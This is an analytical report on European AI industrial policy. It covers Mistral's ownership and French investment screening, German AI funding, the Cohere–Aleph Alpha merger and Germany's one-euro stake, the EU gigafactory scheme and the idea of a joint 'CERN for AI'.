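Mistral could still join the gigafactory scheme as a builder, since it already runs data centres and rents them out. It has not announced that it is joining any bid, and Mensch did not mention one to the inquiry, even when asked about very large sites. He said that France could serve most demand from a network of 100-megawatt sites, and that only training needs large numbers of chips in one place. The list of bidders is not yet public, so Mistral may be a partner or future tenant of one of the consortia.

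### Who controls Mistral?

After the September round, Boero (2026) asked in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* whether Mistral, with its American, Asian and Gulf investors, was still French. The available figures suggest that its capital is international and that its three founders, all French, still run it.

| Shareholder | Known holding | Known power |
|---|---|---|
| The three founders | Not published | Majority control, as of September 2025 |
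| American venture capital funds | Under 30% in May 2026 | None published |
| ASML | About 11% in September 2025 | Advisory seat |
| Samsung | About 5%, if it invested €1 billion | None published |
| Bpifrance | Not published, probably small | None published |

Mistral said in 2025, in a statement carried by Columbia Gorge News, that its founders together kept majority control. It did not repeat this in its announcement of the 2026 round. The founders probably no longer own most of the shares. If American funds held close to 30 percent in May and ASML held 11 percent, everyone else, including the founders, held about 59 percent. The new shares then reduced every earlier holding by about a seventh, which would cut that 59 percent to about 51, and the founders share it with employees, Bpifrance and other investors. If the founders still have majority control, it most likely comes from extra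 voting rights or a shareholder agreement.

Mistral also looks more European than French by sales, with about 30 percent of its revenue coming from France and 75 percent from Europe as a whole. If the French government wanted to dictate what Mistral trains, it would have a small shareholding and perhaps a tenth of the company's software sales to bargain with. Microsoft may well have more influence, depending on how long its contract runs and how easily it can leave.

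The French state's strongest power over Mistral is to block its sale to a foreign buyer. Foreign investors need the economy minister's approval before they invest in activities that touch on public security or national defence, according to the Direction générale du Trésor's *Contrôle des Investissements Étrangers en France* (2025). Mistral's work for the armed forces very probably brings it under these rules. Officials have up to 30 working days to decide whether a deal needs closer study and, if it does, up to 45 more to decide whether to impose conditions or refuse it.

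This power matters because a takeover has seemed possible before. In August 2025, after reports that Apple was considering a bid, the member of parliament Sophia Chikirou asked the government in *Préserver Mistral AI* how it would keep the company French. Mensch has since said that Mistral turns down buyers and intends to list on a stock exchange eventually. His refusal protects Mistral while the founders are in charge, and the minister could still veto a sale if they changed their minds.

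There is no public sign that the state holds a special-rights share in Mistral. France can create these shares only in certain sensitive companies, such as those in the portfolio of the state's shareholding agency, according to a guide from the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. Mistral's public shareholder is Bpifrance, which is separate from that agency. The state could still demand a special-rights share as a condition of approving a foreign takeover. Rimon's *M&A and Foreign Investment Control* describes how it did so in January 2026, when an American group bought the defence supplier LMB Aerospace.

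In the same month, the state refused to let the satellite operator Eutelsat sell its ground antennas to EQT, the Swedish firm that now manages the Scaleup Europe Fund. So France can veto European buyers as well as American ones, although EU law makes European buyers harder to refuse. A German or Dutch company that wanted to merge with Mistral to form a single European developer would need the French economy minister's approval.

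## What is Germany backing?

Germany supports computing sites, a public model project called Soofi, and one company, Cohere–Aleph Alpha. Several federal ministries and state governments each fund part of this. The largest sums come from a private backer, Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. It is building its own data centres and leads Cohere's latest funding round.

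### A budget that is hard to read

The federal government publishes no total for its AI spending. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* (Menhard, 2026) reports an estimate by Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, based on the 2026 budget. Budget items with a clear connection to AI come to just over €800 million, but many of them also fund other things. After examining the individual entries, Agora reduced the figure to a little under €400 million, of which only about €125 million was unambiguously for AI.

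The research ministry controls 72 percent of the €800 million. The digital ministry has 14 percent, or about €110 million, so its minister, Karsten Wildberger, speaks for a policy that other ministries mostly fund. A task force at the digital ministry wants to make Germany an "AI nation" by 2030. It counted about 440 AI measures across the government, some of them overlapping, but gave no amounts. It says its targets do not create any entitlement to funding.

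The draft 2027 budget does not suggest a sudden change. According to Menhard, the digital ministry's largest AI item falls by about 9 percent. The clearest increase is at the economy ministry, where an item for distributed data processing and AI rises from €10 million to €250 million. This item, Germany's fastest-growing for AI, supports a form of European pooling because it is important for the country's part in the Important Projects of Common European Interest, a scheme through which several EU states subsidise the same project.

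The states have their own programmes and sometimes share costs with the federal government. EuroHPC paid half the cost of JUPITER, and the federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest.

Germany also gives some support to Mistral, which it evidently sees as more than a rival to a German champion. The digital ministry, BMDS, has described a partnership in which France and Germany work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration. Ministers from both countries chair the board, and they planned to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026.

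### Telekom's Munich site

Deutsche Telekom opened an AI data centre in Munich in February 2026. The first stage cost about €1 billion. In November, as Bernhard reports, Telekom announced a second stage for just under €250 million, which will double the number of high-performance chips and raise the site's power to 20 megawatts. The second stage probably costs so much less because the first also paid for things Telekom doesn't have to buy again, such as the building and its power supply.

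The customers include Siemens, Daimler Truck, the robotics companies Agile Robots and Wandelbots, and Noxtua, which makes AI for lawyers. Daimler Truck can now test new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven days. Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member in charge of the business, said he had enough interested customers to fill another six or seven floors. He said that money, land and even electricity are available and that the difficult part is finding enough users to earn the money back.

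At about two kilowatts per chip, 20 megawatts can power roughly 10,000 current chips, more than two and a half times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. A developer using the whole site could finish a training run the size of Large 4's in three to four weeks. No German developer has rented close to that much capacity. Most of the named customers use AI to improve trucks, factories or legal work, and the site already offers 40 ready-made models for such purposes.

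That makes Munich a useful test of whether computing sites lead to new AI developers. Telekom filled the site without a public guarantee, but a site operator needs paying customers, and a company that wants to train a frontier model has to raise billions before it can pay for the computing power.

### Schwarz's data centres

Schwarz announced a larger project in November 2025, an €11 billion data centre at Lübbenau, in the eastern state of Brandenburg, with an initial 200 megawatts. It expects to finish the first stage by the end of 2027. The site would then have ten times the power of Telekom's expanded site, and as much as Mistral hopes to have across all its sites by that date. Schwarz presented the project as its own investment, not a state programme.

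The Schwarz Group's computing division, Schwarz Digits, runs the group's own systems and sells cloud services to others under the name STACKIT. Its head, Christian Müller, wants to build Cohere's models directly into STACKIT, according to *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (news agency dpa, in Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026). ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* describes a joint "sovereign" offering on STACKIT, meaning one that keeps customers' data and systems out of reach of American cloud operators.

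This would give Cohere European computing power from an owner with a financial interest in Cohere's success, but the companies have mainly promoted it as a way to serve customers. It is still unclear whether Cohere will also train its largest models in Germany, which matters more for the number of European developers than where a ministry's chatbot runs.

The government's approach to American suppliers is less consistent. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026) criticises the idea that Germany becomes safer if American companies build so many data centres there that the two economies can't be separated. The digital-rights group points to an investor summit at which the government courted Nvidia and Amazon, and to plans for German intelligence services to use Google's cloud software. Its criticism is fair about control, since American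 companies would still own the data centres they build in Germany. But Telekom's Munich site also runs on Nvidia chips, so German ownership removes the dependence on American owners but not on American chips.

### What public money bought with Soofi

Soofi is the public alternative to backing a company. The federal economy ministry gives the project about €20 million, and the research consortium trains its models at Telekom's Munich site. Some of the grant therefore goes to a German computing site as revenue, much as the EU intends with its gigafactory purchases.

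The project's main model, Soofi S, took about as much computing as EuroLLM-22B, so renting the chips would probably have cost a similar amount, less than a tenth of the grant. The rest can pay for researchers, data, experiments and further models. With the grant, Germany got a small open model with good reported results, apart from the contaminated science scores, and a team that knows how to train one from scratch.

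That experience may be worth more than the model. It would help any German company that later wanted to train a larger one, and Soofi's data and methods are public. But the government has not funded Soofi as a frontier project, so Soofi's results are no evidence of what a German public laboratory could do with a frontier budget.

### Aleph Alpha's rise and retreat

Aleph Alpha was once the obvious German champion. Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded it in Heidelberg in 2019, and by 2023 politicians and newspapers treated it as Germany's answer to OpenAI. Its home state, Baden-Württemberg, used its technology in F13, an assistant for civil servants. In November 2023, the company announced more than $500 million in funding from Schwarz, Bosch, SAP and others.

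Much of that money came from sources other than venture capital, including research funding and future orders, which a company cannot spend as freely as money from selling shares. Aleph Alpha raised about $126 million in venture capital in total, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*. Mistral's latest round alone was about 27 times as large.

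Less than a year after the announcement, Aleph Alpha turned from large general models to software for companies and public bodies. According to Deutscher, the company now develops small language models, builds tests to check that they work for a particular customer, and helps install them. It also continued research on running models faster and preventing false answers. The change was a sensible use of limited money, but it left Germany without a company trying to match the leaders.

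### How the merger came about

The companies' plan followed two agreements between the Canadian and German governments. The countries formed a Digital Alliance in December 2025, and on 14 February 2026 Wildberger and his Canadian counterpart, Evan Solomon, signed a declaration on AI at the Munich Security Conference (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). When Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan ten weeks later, Fortune (2026) described it as part of a wider movement among "middle powers", from France to South Korea, to build alternatives to American and Chinese AI.

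Schwarz was probably more important to the deal than either government. It already owned part of Aleph Alpha and pledged €500 million to the combined company. heise online's *AI Collaboration* judges that the deal would likely not have happened without Schwarz Digits. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, gave heise online his own reasons for the deal, citing Aleph Alpha's experience with small models and European languages and its access to European authorities.

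The companies signed the merger agreement on 16 September 2026. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, gives the main terms:

- The combined company keeps the name Cohere and has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.
- Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office becomes a research centre.
- Ilhan Scheer, co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, becomes chief operating officer.
- Weinbach becomes chief research officer, and Gomez stays chief executive.

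The combined company will have more than 1,000 employees. Cohere (2026) promised to invest in both home countries and provide "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". That phrase became more concrete only when the German government took its one-euro stake.

In September, the deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year. German law lets the economy ministry review takeovers by buyers from outside the EU, so Berlin had some bargaining power while the deal was pending. A government largely loses its power to refuse a purchase once the purchase is complete, which is a good reason to ask for lasting rights beforehand. In late November, dpa still described the merger as agreed but not completed.

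### Who is paying for the new Cohere?

On 29 October 2026, Cohere announced the first part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion (about €4.7 billion). If it raises the full amount, it will be worth C$35.7 billion (€23.9 billion), including the new money. That is slightly more than Mistral, whose last round valued it at just over €21 billion.

Schwarz leads the round, joined by the Canadian government, the telecoms company Bell and existing investors such as Nvidia. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value*, reports that Cohere would not say how much it had already secured, except that its finance chief said it was "most of it". dpa first ran a headline that Schwarz was investing billions, then withdrew the word "billions" in *KORREKTUR* (2026) because nobody had disclosed the individual contributions. The best figure for Schwarz's contribution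 is still the €500 million pledge from April, which would buy about 2 percent of the company.

Schwarz will own more than that, because it is also exchanging its Aleph Alpha shares for shares in Cohere. Claw Times, a little-known website that credits The Next Web, reports that Aleph Alpha's shareholders get about 10 percent of the combined company and Cohere's about 90 percent. If this is right, and the full round dilutes everyone equally, the 10 percent falls to about 8. Schwarz could then hold between a little over 2 and about 10 percent, depending on how much of Aleph Alpha it owned.

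### What does one euro buy?

The German government also wants a stake in Cohere, which it would buy for one euro. At the October valuation, one euro buys about four billionths of one percent of the company. The digital ministry confirmed the plan on 26 November after *Der Spiegel* reported it, and the finance ministry has approved it (Knauth, 2026, *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*).

The price of Germany's share in Cohere hardly matters because the share carries special rights, but the exact powers Germany will get are not public. A spokesperson for the digital ministry referred to concrete governance guarantees that protect digital sovereignty. In return for the government's participation, the company promises to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research, development and investment there. Knauth calls the special rights extensive, but neither the ministry's comments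 nor the company's promises include a number of jobs, a sum of money or a list of decisions the government can block.

How much the share is worth depends on the rights it carries. A veto over closing Heidelberg would preserve German research jobs, and a veto over a sale would let Berlin block an American company from buying Cohere. Under the control test, however, only a say over training or release would affect Cohere's independence, and the language about jobs and investment gives little reason to expect one.

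The ministry is also reviewing an investment that *1-Euro-Beteiligung* (2026) describes as clearly larger, but the government has not named an amount. To match Canada's maximum investment, Germany would have to invest about €1.1 billion. That is more than all the AI-related items Agora found in the 2026 federal budget combined, and slightly more than Germany's gigafactory pledge.

### Canada paid more and asked for more

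Canada has committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere in exchange for shares, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The stake would be about 4.5 percent of the company after a full round. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure* records an earlier C$240 million agreement, signed in March 2025, to help Cohere obtain computing power.

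| | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the stake | Up to C$1.6 billion (about €1.1 billion) | €1 |
| Share of Cohere after a full round | Up to about 4.5% | Practically zero |
| Jobs promised | At least 1,000 new technical jobs by 2030 | Jobs secured, no published number |
| Investment promised | At least C$1.7 billion in computing infrastructure by 2030 | Investment secured, no published sum |
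| Company's legal home | Must stay in Canada | Second headquarters in Berlin |
| Means of enforcement | Payment in stages, with regular reports | Special rights, details unpublished |

*Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Solomon presents equity stakes as part of a strategy to keep AI champions from leaving Canada. Because Ottawa is investing in stages, it can also withhold later payments if Cohere breaks its promises. Germany has no payments to withhold, so it must rely on whatever its special rights allow and on its importance as a customer.

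The two sets of promises could conflict. Cohere and Aleph Alpha together have just over 1,000 employees, so 1,000 additional technical jobs in Canada would roughly double the workforce. Unless the German workforce grows at a similar pace, its share of the company would shrink even if Cohere cuts no jobs in Heidelberg.

The promised computing infrastructure is also smaller than it sounds. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, C$1.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) pays for about 30 megawatts, much less than the 200 megawatts Mistral is planning. Cohere may well build or rent much more, since this is only the minimum it owes Canada.

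### A champion or a takeover?

Wildberger believes the merger will create a global AI champion. The best argument for this view is that Aleph Alpha had no realistic way left to become one alone. Cohere had revenue of $240 million in 2025, according to Deutscher, and its subscription business grew by more than 165 percent in the year to September 2026. It can now raise sums that Aleph Alpha never could, and a founder of Aleph Alpha will lead the combined company's research. Gomez told dpa that Cohere intends to compete at the technological frontier, so he is offering Germany more than a software business.

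The product may have a large market. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* cites a McKinsey projection that "sovereign" AI will account for nearly $600 billion in annual spending. This is a forecast in a sales document, and even if it proves right, American companies will compete for that money too.

The evidence strongly suggests that Cohere bought Aleph Alpha. dpa calls the merger a takeover in all but name, and in April a person familiar with the deal told the Canadian news site BetaKit that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. Although the combined company has a second headquarters in Berlin, it keeps Cohere's name and chief executive, Cohere's old shareholders reportedly own nine-tenths of it, and Cohere's agreement with Ottawa commits it to remain a Canadian corporation.

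But a takeover can still produce a champion, so Wildberger and the critics could both be right. They disagree mainly about who the champion will belong to.

### Did Germany lose a developer?

The merger did not reduce the number of independent frontier developers in Europe, because Aleph Alpha had stopped competing at the frontier two years earlier. Germany lost a company it might have built into a contender with several billion euros and a lot of luck, but no investor or government had offered Aleph Alpha that money.

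Germany keeps an indirect share through Schwarz, whose interests are commercial and may differ from the government's. Berlin will also gain some influence through special rights in a larger company with better prospects. As far as is publicly known, it held no such rights in Aleph Alpha when that company was fully German.

If Cohere reached the frontier, it would probably count as a Canadian developer. The main argument for counting it as partly European is Weinbach's role as chief research officer, since someone in that job normally has a large say in what a company trains. But he reports to Gomez, the chief executive in Toronto, who would decide any dispute over money.

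If Canada restricted exports of Cohere's models, as the United States did with Anthropic's in June, a German special-rights share would not override the order. Models already running on Schwarz's servers would be harder to cut off, but Germany would still depend on Canada for new ones. A larger German stake would help only if it came with control over where Cohere develops its models, because at the October valuation even €1 billion would buy little more than 4 percent of the company.

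## Does shared compute bring in more developers or fewer?

Germany has pledged €1 billion for shared computing time and plans to pay one euro for its share in Cohere. The computing money will help any developer that gets time on the machines, while the Cohere share ties one company to Germany. Shared compute could make a national developer cheaper to support, but it could also make having one seem less necessary.

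### A rule for who gets backed

Suppose that investors and a government together keep a developer going when

B + S > C − G.

B is the developer's commercial return, and S is the value its state places on having a developer of its own. C is the cost of staying near the frontier, and G is the help the developer gets from shared compute. The rule is an illustration made for this reference, and the numbers below are invented. *Sovereign AI* (2025) offers a formal planning model that treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. The rule here is cruder because a developer either gets backing or does not.

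Let C be €10 billion a year and S €4 billion. Three candidates expect commercial returns of €7 billion, €5 billion and €3 billion.

| Case | B must exceed | Candidates that enter |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 6 | One (B = 7) |
| Shared compute worth 1.5 | 4.5 | Two (B = 7 and 5) |
| The same, but S falls by 1 | 5.5 | One (B = 7) |
| The same, but S falls by 3 | 7.5 | None |

S might fall because a government that trusts shared access sees less need for a developer of its own. Pooling lowers the bar for entry if G is larger than the fall in S, but that doesn't guarantee another developer. In the third case, pooling lowers the bar and the second candidate still doesn't meet it. Help for the first candidate never changes the number of developers, because that company would have entered anyway.

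A cost of €10 billion falls between Mistral's spending and Anthropic's. Mistral is spending about €1 billion on research and development this year, plus €4 billion on data centres over a longer period. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure.

### Is the help large enough?

The second candidate in the example needs help worth more than €1 billion a year. The first phase of gigafactory purchases is worth at most €2 billion over five years, or €400 million a year across all seven sites. Even if this candidate received all the public compute time in Europe, it would still get well under what it needs.

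If the second phase goes ahead, the purchases could reach €2 billion a year. But only half the public hours at medium sites and 60 percent at large ones are for development and training. Those hours would be worth about €1.1 billion a year, and the second candidate would need roughly 90 percent of them.

No developer will get that much. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026) lists the users to whom the January regulation gives priority: public bodies, industrial users on EU-funded research projects, and small and growing companies with innovation projects. If a hundred users shared the compute equally, each would get €4 million a year in the first phase. The best guide to what a favoured project can expect is OpenEuroLLM's award, worth about €20 million. That is a fiftieth of what the example requires.

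Shared compute could also help indirectly by making computing cheaper for everyone. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies a proposed law on cloud computing and AI, estimates that data-centre capacity in the EU is almost three gigawatts short of demand. Asking prices for small leases in shared European data centres have risen by 51 percent since 2022. Once finished, the seven gigafactories would add at least 930 megawatts, nearly a third of the shortfall. If that lowered prices by 10 percent, a developer that rents €1 billion of computing a year would save €100 million, five times the value of OpenEuroLLM's award. This may be the more important kind of help, although American developers that rent in Europe would benefit equally.

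### Would governments care less about having their own?

Governments have so far paid much less for a national developer than the €4 billion a year in the example. French public bodies buy at most about €100 million a year from Mistral. Canada is investing up to about €1.1 billion in Cohere, in stages. If S is that small, it cannot fall by €3 billion, so pooling can do little harm by reducing it unless governments would pay far more in an emergency.

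The American export order of June 2026 suggests that they might. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the order applied to allies with no published criteria and, at first, no exemptions. A second letter two weeks later exempted certain trusted partners, but only for the more specialised of the two models. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight.

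Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. They conclude that assurances are never fully credible, even among friends. A German minister could similarly doubt that a French developer would help German ministries as quickly as French ones if a cyberattack hit both countries.

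That doubt applies to sharing a developer, but EuroHPC shares chips. Computing time at a gigafactory does not replace a model, so it gives Germany little reason to value a German developer less. The armed forces are even less likely to rely on shared access. Mensch defended military AI in May by arguing that Europe's rivals and adversaries already use it, according to RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres*. A defence ministry will probably not want to process secret data at a site whose largest tenant may be an American cloud company.

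S could still fall for political reasons. A minister who has opened a €5 billion computing site has something to show voters and may feel less pressure to support a company too. German policy hasn't followed that pattern so far, since the government was considering a larger investment in Cohere four months after the tender listed its €1 billion pledge.

Some analysts think governments already value a national developer too highly. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Leicht regards the drive for sovereignty as a miscalibrated reflex that leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery". If governments agreed, S would fall whether or not they pooled compute.

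### Can public budgets keep up?

By Epoch AI's estimates, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a year since 2020. Even at the slower rate, it would rise nearly sixfold in the two years before the first gigafactories open. If C rose that fast, help that covered 15 percent of it at the start, as in the example, would cover less than 3 percent when they open if the amount of help stayed the same.

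Public budgets do not grow like that. Private investment in American AI companies was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 25 times the €10 billion that the EU and its member states might spend on gigafactory hours over the whole scheme. Most of the EU's share still depends on its next long-term budget.

The picture is better for a developer that is content to follow. A fixed level of ability gets cheaper quickly, because better algorithms halve the compute it requires about every eight months. Together with the slower rate of cost growth, this gives a rough price for matching the leaders' results a year late:

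C ÷ 2.4 ÷ 2^(12/8) ≈ C ÷ 6.8,

or about 15 percent of what the leaders now pay for a training run. This may help explain how Mistral stays within about a year of the frontier on a small fraction of their budget. However, 15 percent of a cost that grows 2.4 times a year also grows 2.4 times a year. The calculation also assumes that the follower can work out the leaders' methods, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that money alone does not buy that know-how.

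Growth in frontier computing may be slowing as power, capital and data run short. A slowdown would help Europe more than any plausible increase in the gigafactory budget.

### What do the programmes compete for?

At national level, gigafactory pledges could compete for money with support for a champion, but France's pledge is too small to matter much. At EU level, the January regulation lets up to €4.12 billion move to EuroHPC from research, digital and infrastructure programmes, so the most likely losers are researchers and companies that would have applied for grants. Some of that grant money was spread very thinly. Open Future describes one group of calls that divides €221.8 million among fifteen topics, including quantum photonics, virtual worlds and navigation sensors.

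Every candidate needs the same American-designed chips. Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, says Europe has no equivalent (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). Nearly all major AI chips now depend on one production process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. *Build, don’t block* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI is on track to take 86 percent of that process's output by 2027.

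The gigafactories are unlikely to delay Mistral's chip deliveries by much. When chip factories are full, an extra buyer makes someone else wait, but the gigafactories' order is small and would be spread over several years. The minimum for all seven finished sites is 600,000 H100 equivalents, or about 240,000 current chips. That is less than half the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski give for xAI's Colossus 2 alone.

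Competition for grid connections is much more serious, because they are scarce and local. The European Commission reports waits of three to five years in Italy and Spain and seven to ten in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Some projects have faced delays of up to 13 years. A winning gigafactory consortium has 18 months to open its site, so in practice it must choose one that has a connection or will soon get one. Mistral, Schwarz and the American cloud companies want the same sites.

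The American companies are the strongest competitors for data centre space and power. They lease space before a data centre opens, and some large cloud companies buy land and reserve power without building. European cloud providers get what is left, on worse terms. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65 percent of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. Once finished, the seven gigafactories would equal only about 7.5 percent of the 12.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity that the EU had in 2025. They could still crowd out a European developer in one region, but American demand is the larger problem across the continent.

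Builders have responded by moving away from cities. European sites due in 2026–28 are on average 175 kilometres from a major city, almost four times as far as those finished in 2022–25, according to Reuters data in Social Europe's *Europe’s AI revolution runs on public infrastructure*. Mistral has split its capacity among several fairly small sites, including one of 10 megawatts at Les Ulis, near Paris. Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026) reports that Mensch chose Sweden for its low-carbon electricity. Industrial power in Sweden also costs less than half as much as in Germany.

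Shared computing centres probably hire few researchers away from AI developers. *EU plans for AI (giga)factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025) found that most of the first thirteen AI Factories were outside Europe's leading regions for AI papers, patents and venture capital. The distance limits competition for staff, but it also makes the centres less useful to the people most likely to start an AI company.

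The larger loss is to the United States, where 57 percent of the world's top AI researchers worked in 2022, compared with 16 percent in Britain, France and Germany together. No published figures seem to exist on how many people have moved between European developers and the public centres.

Each gigafactory will have to sell 85 to 90 percent of its first-phase capacity, and Mistral also wants to sell computing to pay for research. They may therefore compete to serve the same banks and manufacturers. Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*, warns of a price war if demand grows more slowly than the builders expect. Gigafactories would then have to compete with "neoclouds", companies such as Nebius and Nscale that specialise in renting out AI chips.

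A price war would help developers that rent their chips and hurt those that own them. In the entry rule, it raises G for a newcomer and lowers B for Mistral. Cheap shared compute could therefore help a second European developer start while weakening Mistral.

In Germany, the shared scheme could strengthen the national champion. Schwarz Digits is competing with Telekom for a gigafactory, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026). If it wins, the EU and Germany will be paying a company whose parent group is leading Cohere's funding round.

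### Does public money replace private money?

Free computing time adds nothing if the developer spends that much less of its own money. No study seems to have measured this for public AI compute. The closest evidence is about research subsidies, and it is mixed. *Socioeconomic driving forces of scientific research* (2018) says the results of a large literature are ambiguous. It cites Wallsten, who found that public money crowded out private research spending, and Robson, who found that the two rose one-for-one. *Complementarity between private and public investment in R&D* (2009) reports that some work found a positive effect, while studies of subsidies across several industries found a small tendency towards crowding out.

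Company size may explain some of the disagreement. Bronzini and Iachini (2014), cited in *Evaluating Public Supports to the Investment Activities of Business Firms* (2020), studied a regional subsidy in northern Italy. They compared companies that scored just above the threshold for a grant with companies just below it. Overall, the grants did not significantly raise investment, but small companies increased theirs by about the amount they received, while larger ones apparently did not.

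If AI compute works in the same way, giving computing hours to a university group or a start-up makes possible models that would not otherwise exist, while giving them to Mistral mostly saves the company money. EuroHPC's record so far is consistent with this. However, the recipients small enough to need the help are also the furthest from the frontier, which makes it harder for shared compute to increase the number of developers.

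Public purchases could also displace private construction. Sieker's list of planned European sites includes four by the French company Sesterce, with a combined 740,000 H100 equivalents by 2028, more than the minimum for all seven finished gigafactories. Many such sites are announced but never built. But if investors would have built even half of this capacity without public help, some of the €20 billion that the Commission hopes to attract would have come anyway.

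### Fewer, more or no effect?

Several critics describe how pooling could reduce the number of European developers, though hardly anyone predicts outright that it will. Open Future worries that if European demand falls short, American companies will rent the sites instead and public money will subsidise them. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* expresses doubt that contracts with private builders are a good way to decide who gets access. The Commission's own evidence on how American companies secure the best sites supports these worries, as does Mensch's warning that they will buy up France's spare electricity.

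The critics' argument about subsidies is weaker than their argument about access. The EU and the host government pay for hours that they receive, so an American tenant benefits only if these public buyers overpay or if their guarantee makes the whole site cheaper to finance. The tenant could also lease elsewhere in Europe and use a scarce grid connection there. But one long lease can leave a European developer with no chips to rent.

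The Commission argues that shared compute brings in more developers. Open Future quotes von der Leyen as saying in September 2025 that gigafactories support start-ups that "develop, train, and deploy their next-generation AI models". ChinaTechNews' *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the seven sites would more than double the capacity of the existing public network. Companies that want to build them agree with the Commission. Nokia's Mikko Hautala told Stan that Europe's AI ambitions depend on infrastructure it can trust. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend pooled regional capability, but as one protection among several, because they think almost no state can match the leaders.

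The argument that shared compute brings in more developers is strongest for a company that could train a good model but cannot yet raise billions. Free compute hours would let it show investors what it can do. Domyn, with its EUROPA prize, is the closest real example. But few companies are in that position. The Nordic-Baltic bid, for example, brings together network, cloud and energy-storage companies, none of which develops frontier models.

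Sieker's argument most directly supports the third view, that compute is not the main obstacle. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10^25 operations, only two of them European, both from Mistral. Sieker attributes this to shortages of talent and compute and to limits on the use of data, and notes that the Commission, by contrast, treats compute as decisive. Gigafactories planned for frontier training need customers that train frontier models, and Europe has only one. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, agrees that Europe needs more compute but calls it "no magic pill". Chinese developers have built very capable models despite export controls on chips, which suggests that skill can partly make up for a shortage of compute.

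Mensch thinks customers matter most. In April he said that public purchasing could decide whether European technology survives (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Public procurement critical for the ‘survival’ of European tech, Mistral CEO says*). He has an obvious interest in such a policy, but the history of cloud computing supports his view. The European Commission attributes the early growth of the American cloud companies partly to large government contracts, starting with a $600 million order from the CIA to Amazon in 2013. In the EU's procurement database for 2024, only 0.34 percent of contract awards were for cloud and AI computing services.

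Mistral's own conduct is the best evidence that a shortage of compute holds back the one developer Europe has. In August the company had customers, capital and skilled researchers, but it still had to reserve most of its new capacity for customers. It has also warned that a lack of data centres could become a roadblock for AI in Europe. However, Mistral lacks far more compute than the shared scheme would allocate to any one company.

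The first phase of the gigafactories will therefore most likely have no effect on the number of developers. The second phase could change that if governments gave most of the training hours to one or two companies. For that to happen, most of the eighteen countries that have signed the procurement agreement would have to accept that the hours they paid for went to a developer in another country.

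## Would a joint European AI laboratory replace national ones?

Few governments want to pay for computing time that mostly goes to a company in another country. A jointly owned laboratory would avoid this problem, but it could make national champions redundant. The laboratory that seven European countries launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 probably won't replace them, because it is small, leaves existing companies alone and may not build general-purpose models. Some older proposals go much further.

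### "CERN for AI" and "Airbus for AI"

CERN's 25 member states share physics machines that few of them could afford alone. Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association called for a European equivalent for AI in 2021, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. People have since applied the CERN label to quite different things. Process Excellence Network quotes Ursula von der Leyen describing the InvestAI gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI", but a gigafactory rents out chips and has no common research team.

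In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues that European science has been slow to adopt AI partly because Europe lacks trustworthy AI of its own. As a remedy, it proposes a "CERN for AI", by which it means an actual, jointly governed laboratory that could train frontier models.

One weakness of the comparison with CERN is that companies sell frontier models, unlike particle collisions. If a public laboratory gave away a good model, Mistral could build on it, but some of Mistral's customers would no longer need to pay for its models.

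CEPS's *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed existing proposals for pooling resources. CEPS doubted that market forces alone would produce a fully European language model, and noted that Mistral's €600 million investment round had come largely from North American companies. Mistral has since raised another €4.7 billion and trained a trillion-parameter model from scratch. The market has done better than CEPS feared, although much of the money still came from outside Europe.

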